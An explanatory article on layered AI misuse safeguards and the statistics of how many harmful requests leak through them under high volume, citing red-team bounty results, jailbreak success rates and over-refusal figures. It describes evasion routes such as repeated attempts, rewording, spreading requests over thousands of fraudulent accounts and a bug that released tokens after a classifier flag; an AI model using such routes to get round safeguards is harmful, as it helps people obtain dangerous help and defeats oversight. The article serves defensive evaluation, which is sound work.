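# How Layered Safeguards Against AI Misuse Fail Under High Request Volume

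## What are the layers, and what does high volume change?

Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of an AI model. Examples of harmful output include working malware and advice on making a toxin. No safeguard works every time, so developers put several in a row. Each safeguard is a layer, and all the layers of one service are its stack. OpenAI describes its stack in *Path to Astra* (2026) as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and "offline detection and threat disruption", meaning investigation after the event. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless.

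These systems process enormous amounts of text even on a quiet day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that scale, rare failures happen all the time. Large numbers of harmful requests add to the trouble, but they affect the layers differently: some let more through, some run out of staff, and a few work better.

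### One request, from sign-up to ban

When someone sends a single request for something the provider forbids, a typical stack handles it in eight steps: account checks, a rate limit, an input classifier, the model's own refusal, an output classifier, logging, human review and a ban. Companies merge some of these steps and reorder others.

Account checks happen before a user sends any request, when the provider decides whether to grant access and on what terms. In *Safety best practices*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, OpenAI recommends that users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or an ID card lowers the risk further. Anthropic also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. Some permissions require a stricter check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, vetted security and biology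 researchers can get kinds of help that the company withholds from everyone else. An account check happens once and gives the provider no information about the person's later requests.

The rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, one account may send in a minute or a day. The check is instant because it only uses a counter. It does not examine content, so a harmful request passes unless the account has already used up its allowance.

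Then an input classifier scores the request. It runs on every request, so it has to be fast and use little compute. OpenAI therefore uses a cascade, in which one classifier screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a second that uses more compute. For Astra, the first classifier determines only whether a message concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety rules determines where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The cascade thus covers both the request and the reply, so input and output classifiers are less distinct in practice than in a diagram. Anthropic runs several classifiers side by side, each for one type of harm. When one is triggered, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and it stops the answer altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

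If the request gets this far, the model itself has to decline it. Developers train models to do so, and the decision needs no extra step because it is part of producing the reply. Astra has an ordinary refusal boundary and a more cautious one that OpenAI switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. After a refusal, the person can still reword the question and send it again.

An output classifier checks what the model produces. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes to produce each word. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply, and the user waits while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

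After that the answer is out, and nothing later in the stack can take it back. What remains is logging, review and enforcement.

Every later layer depends on logging, which makes no decisions itself. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its reviewers can open stored prompts and replies only after its monitoring system has flagged them, according to *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. A flag is a mark that a layer puts on a request, and it may cause the system to block the request, pass it to another layer or send it to a person. Customers with very confidential data can apply to be exempt from human review, though Microsoft acknowledges in *Abuse monitoring* that detection may then be less accurate.

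Human review comes after several filters. At Microsoft, software first scores each customer's pattern of use, then a sample of the flagged material may go to an automated reviewer, and a person may step in when the automated reviewer is unavailable or not confident enough. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a larger role for people in handling threats of violence. Trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and decide whether to act, escalate or dismiss the case. For biological and cyber risks, the Astra card describes a smaller role, with deeper automated review for accounts that cross a threshold and manual review "in certain cases". In all of these systems, reviewers depend on software to flag cases first. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential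 abuse". OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists user reports alongside automated detection, but a person who has just received forbidden help is unlikely to report it.

Finally, the provider can act against the account. OpenAI's options range from extra monitoring, stricter blocking and the loss of particular capabilities up to a ban. When OpenAI finds a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Microsoft deliberately moves more slowly except in severe or recurring cases, emailing the customer and typically allowing a chance to explain or fix the problem.

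Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, distinguishes preventative techniques from monitoring-based restrictions, which respond to one attempt by limiting the next. Monitoring-based restrictions therefore can't prevent the first harmful answer. How much that matters depends on how much harm one answer can do. OpenAI says it worries less about a single biology reply getting past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If so, a ban partway through the project would be very useful, though it would come too late if one answer were enough to cause the harm.

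### Leak rate, false positive rate and base rate

A layer's leak rate is the share of harmful requests it fails to stop. Papers also call this the miss rate or the attack success rate. The layer's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Its classifier has a leak rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it catches 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in eleven of the 10,940 flags is for a harmful request.

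That last figure is a result of the low base rate, because there are so many harmless requests that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the harmful requests caught. It surprises people because error rates of 5% and 1% both sound low. A developer can lower the false positive rate by flagging only more blatant requests, but this raises the leak rate.

### What more traffic does to each layer

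Suppose now that harmful requests rise tenfold, to 10,000 a day, while harmless traffic stays as it was.

Classifiers and refusals assess requests as they arrive. If the new requests resemble the old ones, the number of harmful requests these layers miss grows in proportion to volume. The classifier in the example now misses 500 a day, but its leak rate is still 5%, so a dashboard that tracks only the rate will show no problem.

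Suppose a human review team can properly examine 500 flagged items a day (its review capacity). On the quiet day, its review coverage, the share of flagged items that a person examines, is 4.6%. During a flood, the classifier produces 9,500 correct flags on top of the same 9,990 false ones, and coverage drops to 2.6% even though the reviewers are as good at the job as before. Hiring takes months, so the team can't add reviewers in time for a flood that arrives in an afternoon.

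Stateful monitoring, by contrast, gains evidence as one actor sends more requests, because it looks across many requests, sessions or accounts instead of judging each request alone. Microsoft's abuse score rises with the volume and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as recurring attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. The same evidence helps justify bans, since a single odd question is weak grounds for closing an account but the case is strong after forty in a week.

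Rate limits restrict volume directly, but they apply per account. If each account is capped at 100 requests a day, an actor with 1,000 accounts can send 100,000 a day.

### Three kinds of flood

The number of harmful requests is not very informative unless we know who is sending them. For example, 10,000 requests could come from thousands of unconnected people, one persistent account, or one actor using many accounts.

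Many unconnected people might try a trick for getting past the safeguards that is spreading online, each sending two or three requests. No account builds up much of a history or reaches a rate limit, and banning one person doesn't stop the others. The provider can still notice the surge in its overall traffic. Anthropic has a tool that groups conversations into broad topic clusters, partly to measure how common a given harm is, but the clusters don't identify who is responsible. The leaked answers are also scattered across many people. If OpenAI is right that serious biological harm takes long, tailored help, then fifty answers leaked to fifty strangers are less dangerous than fifty leaked to one person.

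Layered safeguards handle high volume best when all the attempts come from one account, at least after the fact. Repeated attempts still improve the attacker's chances against layers that judge each request alone. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra's refusals, where the model succeeds at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. But each failed attempt can also add to the record against the account, so the attacker has to get a useful answer before the account is banned.

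An actor with many accounts can make as many attempts as a persistent user while each account looks like a casual user's. OpenAI's threat model for cyber misuse includes a user who spreads individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. The best public example of the scale possible involves copying models rather than weapons. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account, to train their own models on the answers. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* adds that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

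Anthropic did catch these campaigns. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), it said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. But that is evidence about the whole group of accounts, and a monitor can use it only after something has linked the accounts. Even within one account, requests may not be linked to the people who sent them. When a business builds an app on OpenAI's models, all its customers may reach OpenAI through one account. OpenAI offers an optional "safety identifier" that the business can use to mark which end user sent each request.

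### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Stacking safeguards follows the principle of defence in depth, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power and computer security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as multiple independent and redundant layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust. For example, if one fire suppression system fails, another backs it up.

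In 1990, James Reason of the University of Manchester gave the best-known illustration of this idea, the Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Both ideas invite the same assumption, that the holes in different layers mostly do not line up. The arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Put a second layer behind the classifier from the example, also with a leak rate of 5%. If the two fail independently, their joint leak rate (the share of harmful requests that both let through) is the product of the two rates:

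0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, two or three of the original 1,000 get past both. But if the second layer misses exactly the requests that the first one misses, the joint leak rate is still 5%, all 50 get through, and the second layer adds only cost and false positives. Real stacks will usually fall somewhere between these two cases, and the leak rates of the individual layers are not enough to determine where.

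Reason's model came from the study of accidents, and it applies imperfectly to people who mean harm. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on patient safety, describes holes that open and close at random, and says the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Someone trying to misuse an AI model acts deliberately. They can try one slice after another until they find a way through, then send the rest of their requests the same way. Barriers can also lose their independence without an adversary, so the Commission's guidance on changes to a nuclear plant tells engineers to check that the barriers stay independent and that the change adds no new shared cause of failure. In biology, OpenAI similarly trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

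## How much does each layer let through?

The 5% leak rates in the earlier example were hypothetical. Developers have published real figures for two kinds of layer: classifiers, and the refusals they train into models. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which has built two generations of one classifier system and paid people to break both. (Attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming.)

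### Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added an input classifier and an output classifier to a Claude model. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

The name comes from the "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content that the researchers wrote to generate training data. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote permitted and forbidden requests and replies, and the researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new data.

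The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that each work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry less about one harmful answer getting through, partly because a non-expert trying to make a weapon can't check whether it is correct. A method that works at every step is far more useful to that person.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another model graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine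 contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail instead of half, no report contained answers to more than five.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial service. So Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version from smaller models, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. They discarded any attack prompt that failed even against a model without safety training, and reserved 5,681 prompts for testing that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attacks with refusal training alone, and to less than 5% with the classifiers added. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They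 also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results come from two versions of the system. Participants in the bounty programme spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, but they did not attack the version that refused an additional 0.38%.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the prototype's layers one at a time, on a random tenth of the bounty prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards because participants had often reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer harmful.

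### Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026

Further testing at Anthropic showed that scoring requests and replies separately misses some harmful replies, because they look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the whole exchange as the reply grows. It worked better than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the output.

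In a two-stage cascade, a small model screens every exchange and passes what it flags, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier about three times its size. The small model can produce many false positives because a flag only triggers a second check. Together with newer base models and engineering improvements, the cascade cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. The small model still ran on every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

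The final version replaces the small model with a linear activation probe, which reuses the activations that the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. At each token *t*, the probe multiplies these activations (ψ) by a set of learned weights (*W*) and adds a constant:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

A high score from the probe suggests harmful content. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that scoring takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A single token's score is noisy, and one spike could cut off a harmless answer, so they average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in deployment. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat,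 a public collection of real chatbot logs.

In the production system the probe runs on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines both scores, because the two err on partly different exchanges:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. It flagged fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

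Red-teamers attacked all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues record a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions and each answer has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
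|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest result here. The refusal rate improved less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer requests than the production system.

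The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the rules partway through. For the cascade and the production system, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and stopped counting queries against a credit allowance. Better rewards and more help should make vulnerabilities easier to find. Removing the allowance could lower the number found per query, since participants may send more queries for each vulnerability without that limit.

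Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system had no universal jailbreak, because nobody got it to answer all eight questions at half detail in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. But in a footnote they describe universal jailbreaks as methods that consistently work on a majority of the target questions, and the one vulnerability in the table got answers to at least six of the eight. By that definition, the system may well have had a universal jailbreak.

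According to another footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but needed "substantial effort and automated tools". The bounty participants had sent 569,000 queries to the same system without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how the experts fared against the production system.

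### OpenAI's monitors and refusals

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has separate figures for three layers protecting a model that can browse the web and use a computer. Two of the layers, a biology classifier and a reasoning monitor, form a cascade like Astra's.

OpenAI reports recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant items that a layer catches, so the leak rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The biology classifier has a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so it misses 4% of all biology content, most of which is presumably harmless. The reasoning monitor has a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, but its 16.2% leak rate comes from a different and deliberately hard test, made up of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor.

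In a cascade, the second stage only receives what the first stage flags, so unlike an independent second layer, it can't catch what the first one misses. The whole cascade therefore can't catch more than its first stage does. If both recall figures applied to the same harmful content, and the stages erred independently, the cascade would catch 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804 of it and leak 19.6%, more than either stage alone. The true leak is probably much lower, since a reply detailed enough to be dangerous should be easy to recognise as biology, and ordinary harmful requests should be easier to judge than OpenAI's test cases.

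The third layer is the model's own refusal training. In published tests, its effectiveness ranges from almost perfect to almost useless, and much of that variation comes from the choice of test prompts.

| Model, without other safeguards | Test prompts | Share that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attacks that all worked on a model without safety training | 86% |
| ChatGPT agent | Written by red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | 12.1% |
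| ChatGPT agent | Adversarial sample resembling production traffic | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severe biology requests | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severe biology attacks designed to beat earlier models | 89.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Severe biology requests | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Severe biology attacks designed to beat earlier models | 1.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, let through 5.7% of prompts on one biology test and 89.7% on another. OpenAI expected the higher figure because automated attackers had written that test's prompts to get past its earlier models. Since the prompts weren't written to attack Astra, they make its improvement look slightly larger than it is. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training. Of the areas tested, Astra was weakest in cybersecurity, where it failed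 to refuse 8.5% of the attacks.

An outside test found a much higher leak rate than OpenAI's 0.2%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a safeguarded configuration of Astra a mix of harmless requests and requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, so 17.1% got through. Some of the difference must come from disagreement about which requests a model should refuse. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers Sol did give varied widely in risk.

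### Layers without a published rate

Neither of these OpenAI cards gives a leak rate for account checks, human review or bans. The closest evidence is a trial OpenAI ran before releasing ChatGPT agent, in which it sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process put every active red-teamer in the high-risk queue for human review, and staff banned the accounts. That is a good result, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people were involved. The red-teamers were also assigned to attack the model, and someone who asks one forbidden question among fifty ordinary ones would be harder to notice.

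A leak rate hardly applies to a rate limit, since a rate limit doesn't examine content. A more useful measure for bans would be the number of harmful answers an account obtains before the provider closes it, but OpenAI's cards don't include that either.

Tests of a classifier's judgement also don't cover the software that connects the layers. During the bounty programme for the prototype, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that amounted to jailbreaks, and concluded that developers need to test the system end to end.

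### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. A layer that refuses everything has a leak rate of zero, so a leak rate means little without the matching false positive rate.

Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for their input and output classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. On WildChat, the limits were 0.5 extra percentage points for longer conversations and 5% for single questions. On a set of questions designed to provoke needless refusals, the limit was 5 extra points. OpenAI instead required a recall of at least 0.95 from its biology classifier for ChatGPT agent and accepted the resulting precision.

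Both choices make sense given what happens after a flag. If OpenAI's biology classifier wrongly flags a harmless message, another model runs one extra check, whereas a user loses an answer if Claude's classifiers make the same mistake. Cunningham and colleagues also set a lenient threshold for the first stage of their cascade, so that it flagged the vast majority of known red-team examples, and a strict one for the second stage, which can refuse.

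A threshold set on one kind of traffic won't flag the same share of another. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the cascade's second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the whole cascade refused 0.036% of traffic. The rate can also be higher than expected. Sharma and colleagues found more false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a student or a working chemist will be wrongly flagged more often than the average suggests.

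*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares several types of detector on a related problem, detecting malicious instructions in the text that a model processes. No detector was best in every setting, and the results were sensitive to the threshold. The paper separates two questions that research papers often merge, which are whether a detector tends to score attacks higher than harmless prompts and how many attacks it catches at a threshold a company can accept. A detector can do well on the first and badly on the second if many attacks score above most harmless prompts but below the threshold. Since most real traffic is harmless, a company has to set a high threshold to avoid flagging too many harmless prompts, and an average over all thresholds is a poor guide to performance at that level.

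Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved methods to the prototype's original set of weapons topics, refusals on Claude.ai traffic fell from 44% to about 1.74%. Attack success on the bounty prompts also fell, though no red-teamer had targeted the new version. In SecureBio's test, however, Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (82.9% compared with 66.2%) but allowed fewer harmless ones (95.3% compared with 99%).

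A fall in flags is hard to interpret by itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi reports that Anthropic announced its safety classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and that the share of tasks that set them off on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Anthropic attributes much of this to fewer false positives. A looser threshold would also lower both numbers, and ruling that out requires knowing the leak rate before and after the change.

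### Rates of what?

The figures in this section count prompts, questions, vulnerabilities or hours of work. These units can't be converted into one another, and confusing them can make a layer look thousands of times stronger than it is.

Participants found one vulnerability in the production system in 198,000 queries. That vulnerability is a method, and most of the queries were presumably steps in someone's search for a method, so dividing one by 198,000 to get 0.0005% does not give a leak rate. A method that got only five of the eight questions answered would not have been counted. Someone with a method that works on six of the eight has a leak rate of at least 75% on those eight questions, however many queries it took to find the method.

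The prototype's 0.5%, by contrast, is a share of prompts, so it depends on which prompts are included. Only about 16% of the prompts tested got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, so the layers had nothing to stop in the rest. Dividing 0.5% by 16% gives a leak rate of about 3% among the prompts that posed a threat.

The number of questions a model answers indicates how much of a dangerous project it would help with. In the bounty programme for the prototype, the most successful participant combined several attacks to get full-detail answers to six of the ten questions. This count depends heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty succeeded on the easiest. The grading is also uncertain, because Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated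 checklist and often contained less useful information than their scores implied.

Hours are the most intuitive measure of effort, but they also depend the most on who is doing the work. Attackers found one vulnerability in the production system in 1,736 hours, but the person who found it needed only 30. The total includes the time of everyone who found nothing. It also hides differences in pace. Attackers sent 198,000 queries in those 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that scripts sent many of them. Such automation increases the number of queries per vulnerability but leaves the hours almost unchanged. OpenAI reports some of its effort on Astra in computing time, an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion of its automated red-teaming, which can't be sensibly converted into a person's working hours.

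None of these tests measures what share of the harmful requests in a provider's real traffic get a useful answer. A provider expecting many harmful requests would most want to know this share, because even a small one adds up at high volume. It would be hard to measure directly because the requests a classifier misses are unmarked in the logs, among millions of harmless ones. The provider could count them only by finding them some other way.

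## What does a small leak rate add up to at high volume?

A developer without a measured leak rate for real traffic can assume one and work out the consequences. For example, a hypothetical service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its safeguards together let through 2% of the harmful requests, it answers 20 of them a day. If harmful requests rise twentyfold to 20,000 a day and the leak rate stays the same, it answers 400.

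### Counting leaks

If *N* harmful requests arrive and each has a probability *p* of leaking, each adds *p* to the expected number of leaks, for a total of *Np*. This holds even if the leaks are connected, for example because many people use the same trick. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn test results into expected incidents, and shows how much the results depend on the definition of a failure. On 90 shared prompts, widening the definition to include replies that didn't refuse or made no sense changed the ratios between models' failure rates.

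The chance of at least one leak takes another step. The stack stops any one request with probability 1 − *p*. If requests leak independently, it stops all *N* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The invented service has about a two-in-a-billion chance of getting through a normal day without a leak. To have an even chance, it would need to cut its leak rate from 2% to 0.07%, or to 0.0035% during the surge.

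A service that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have two or three and more than a third have none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, but a footnote puts the chance of at least one at roughly 1, which is the expected number.

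### Why the average misleads

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the formula above to one person who keeps sending the same harmful request. It calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 attempts. But it warns that the formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty, and they differ a lot.

An average leak rate of 2% can arise in different ways. If every attempt at every request has an independent 2% chance of leaking, at least one of fifty attempts at a request will succeed 64% of the time. If instead 2% of requests always leak and the rest never do, trying a request fifty times still succeeds only 2% of the time. A developer can't tell which is true from the daily total, because if 1,000 people each send one different request, about 20 leak either way.

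Real models fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own leak probability and assumes these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The average leak rate is α/(α + β). In an invented example with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, the average is also 2%, but about 43% of requests leak less than once in a thousand attempts and about 5% leak more than once in ten.

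| How the 2% average arises | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Requests vary (α = 0.2, β = 9.8) | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| 2% of requests always leak, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For the same average leak rate, repeated attempts at one randomly chosen request are always less likely to succeed if the rate varies between requests than if it is uniform. The easy requests leak early, so later attempts go to the ones that rarely leak. Under the beta model, the share of requests that still haven't leaked after a large number of attempts *N* shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), much more slowly than the (1 − *p*)^*N* of the uniform case. If some requests never leak, the success rate levels off below 100%.

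Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two AI models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would leak within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed leak rate directly gave an average error of 12.04 points, because that method assumes that a request that didn't leak in 100 attempts never will. In one case, that method predicted 77% when the true figure was 93%. The fitted α and β describe one set of requests and one attack method, so a developer can't apply them to a new kind of traffic.

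Angell and colleagues show how widely the leak rate can vary between requests. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave only its single most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If every Llama sample had carried a 1.6% chance of harm, all 313 requests would have produced many harmful answers, but about a quarter produced none.

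These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would, by itself, make 63% of the requests look as if they had leaked. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so the judge must have been more reliable than that on its answers. But when a single hit in 10,000 samples counts as a leak, even a very low error rate can inflate the result. The tests also covered models without classifiers around them.

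Variation in risk between requests gives less protection if people change their wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A request that looks safe after thousands of identical attempts may therefore be much more likely to get a harmful answer when reworded.

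Even a routine setting like temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, can change the pattern. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) compared temperatures on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. A developer who tracked only the average would have missed most of that change.

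### What a clean test proves

Developers often test a safeguard and find no failures. That doesn't mean the leak rate is zero, and a simple rule gives an upper limit. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests all coming back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer who sees no leaks in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 3/*n*. This explains why taking observed rates at face value failed so badly in Feng and colleagues' work. A request that never leaked in 100 attempts could still have a leak rate of up to 3%, and at that rate a leak within 1,000 attempts is almost certain.

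At the invented service, 1,000 clean tests would be consistent with a leak rate of up to 0.3%, or up to three expected leaks on a normal day and 60 during the surge. To be 95% confident of no more than one expected leak a day, the developer needs about three clean tests for every harmful request it might receive in a day, which is 3,000 tests for normal volume and 60,000 for the surge.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble the requests that will arrive. A hundred questions asked ten times each provide less evidence than a thousand different questions, since the ten repeats mostly measure the same thing. If the people sending requests are more skilled than the testers, the limit doesn't apply to their requests.

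### Forecasting failures that tests don't find

Counting failures wastes information, because a request that a model nearly answered looks the same as one it would never answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each request came. They call the chance that one reply to a query shows the harmful behaviour its "elicitation probability". For *n* different queries with one reply each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

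1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test will usually miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. They convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*), and compare the scores with how rare such risky queries are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts a roughly straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives an estimate of the riskiest query's probability in a much larger deployment.

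To test their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

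The errors could be very large, though. Averaged on a logarithmic scale across all settings, the error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones. The better method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72%. Underestimating is usually the worse mistake for a safety team, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

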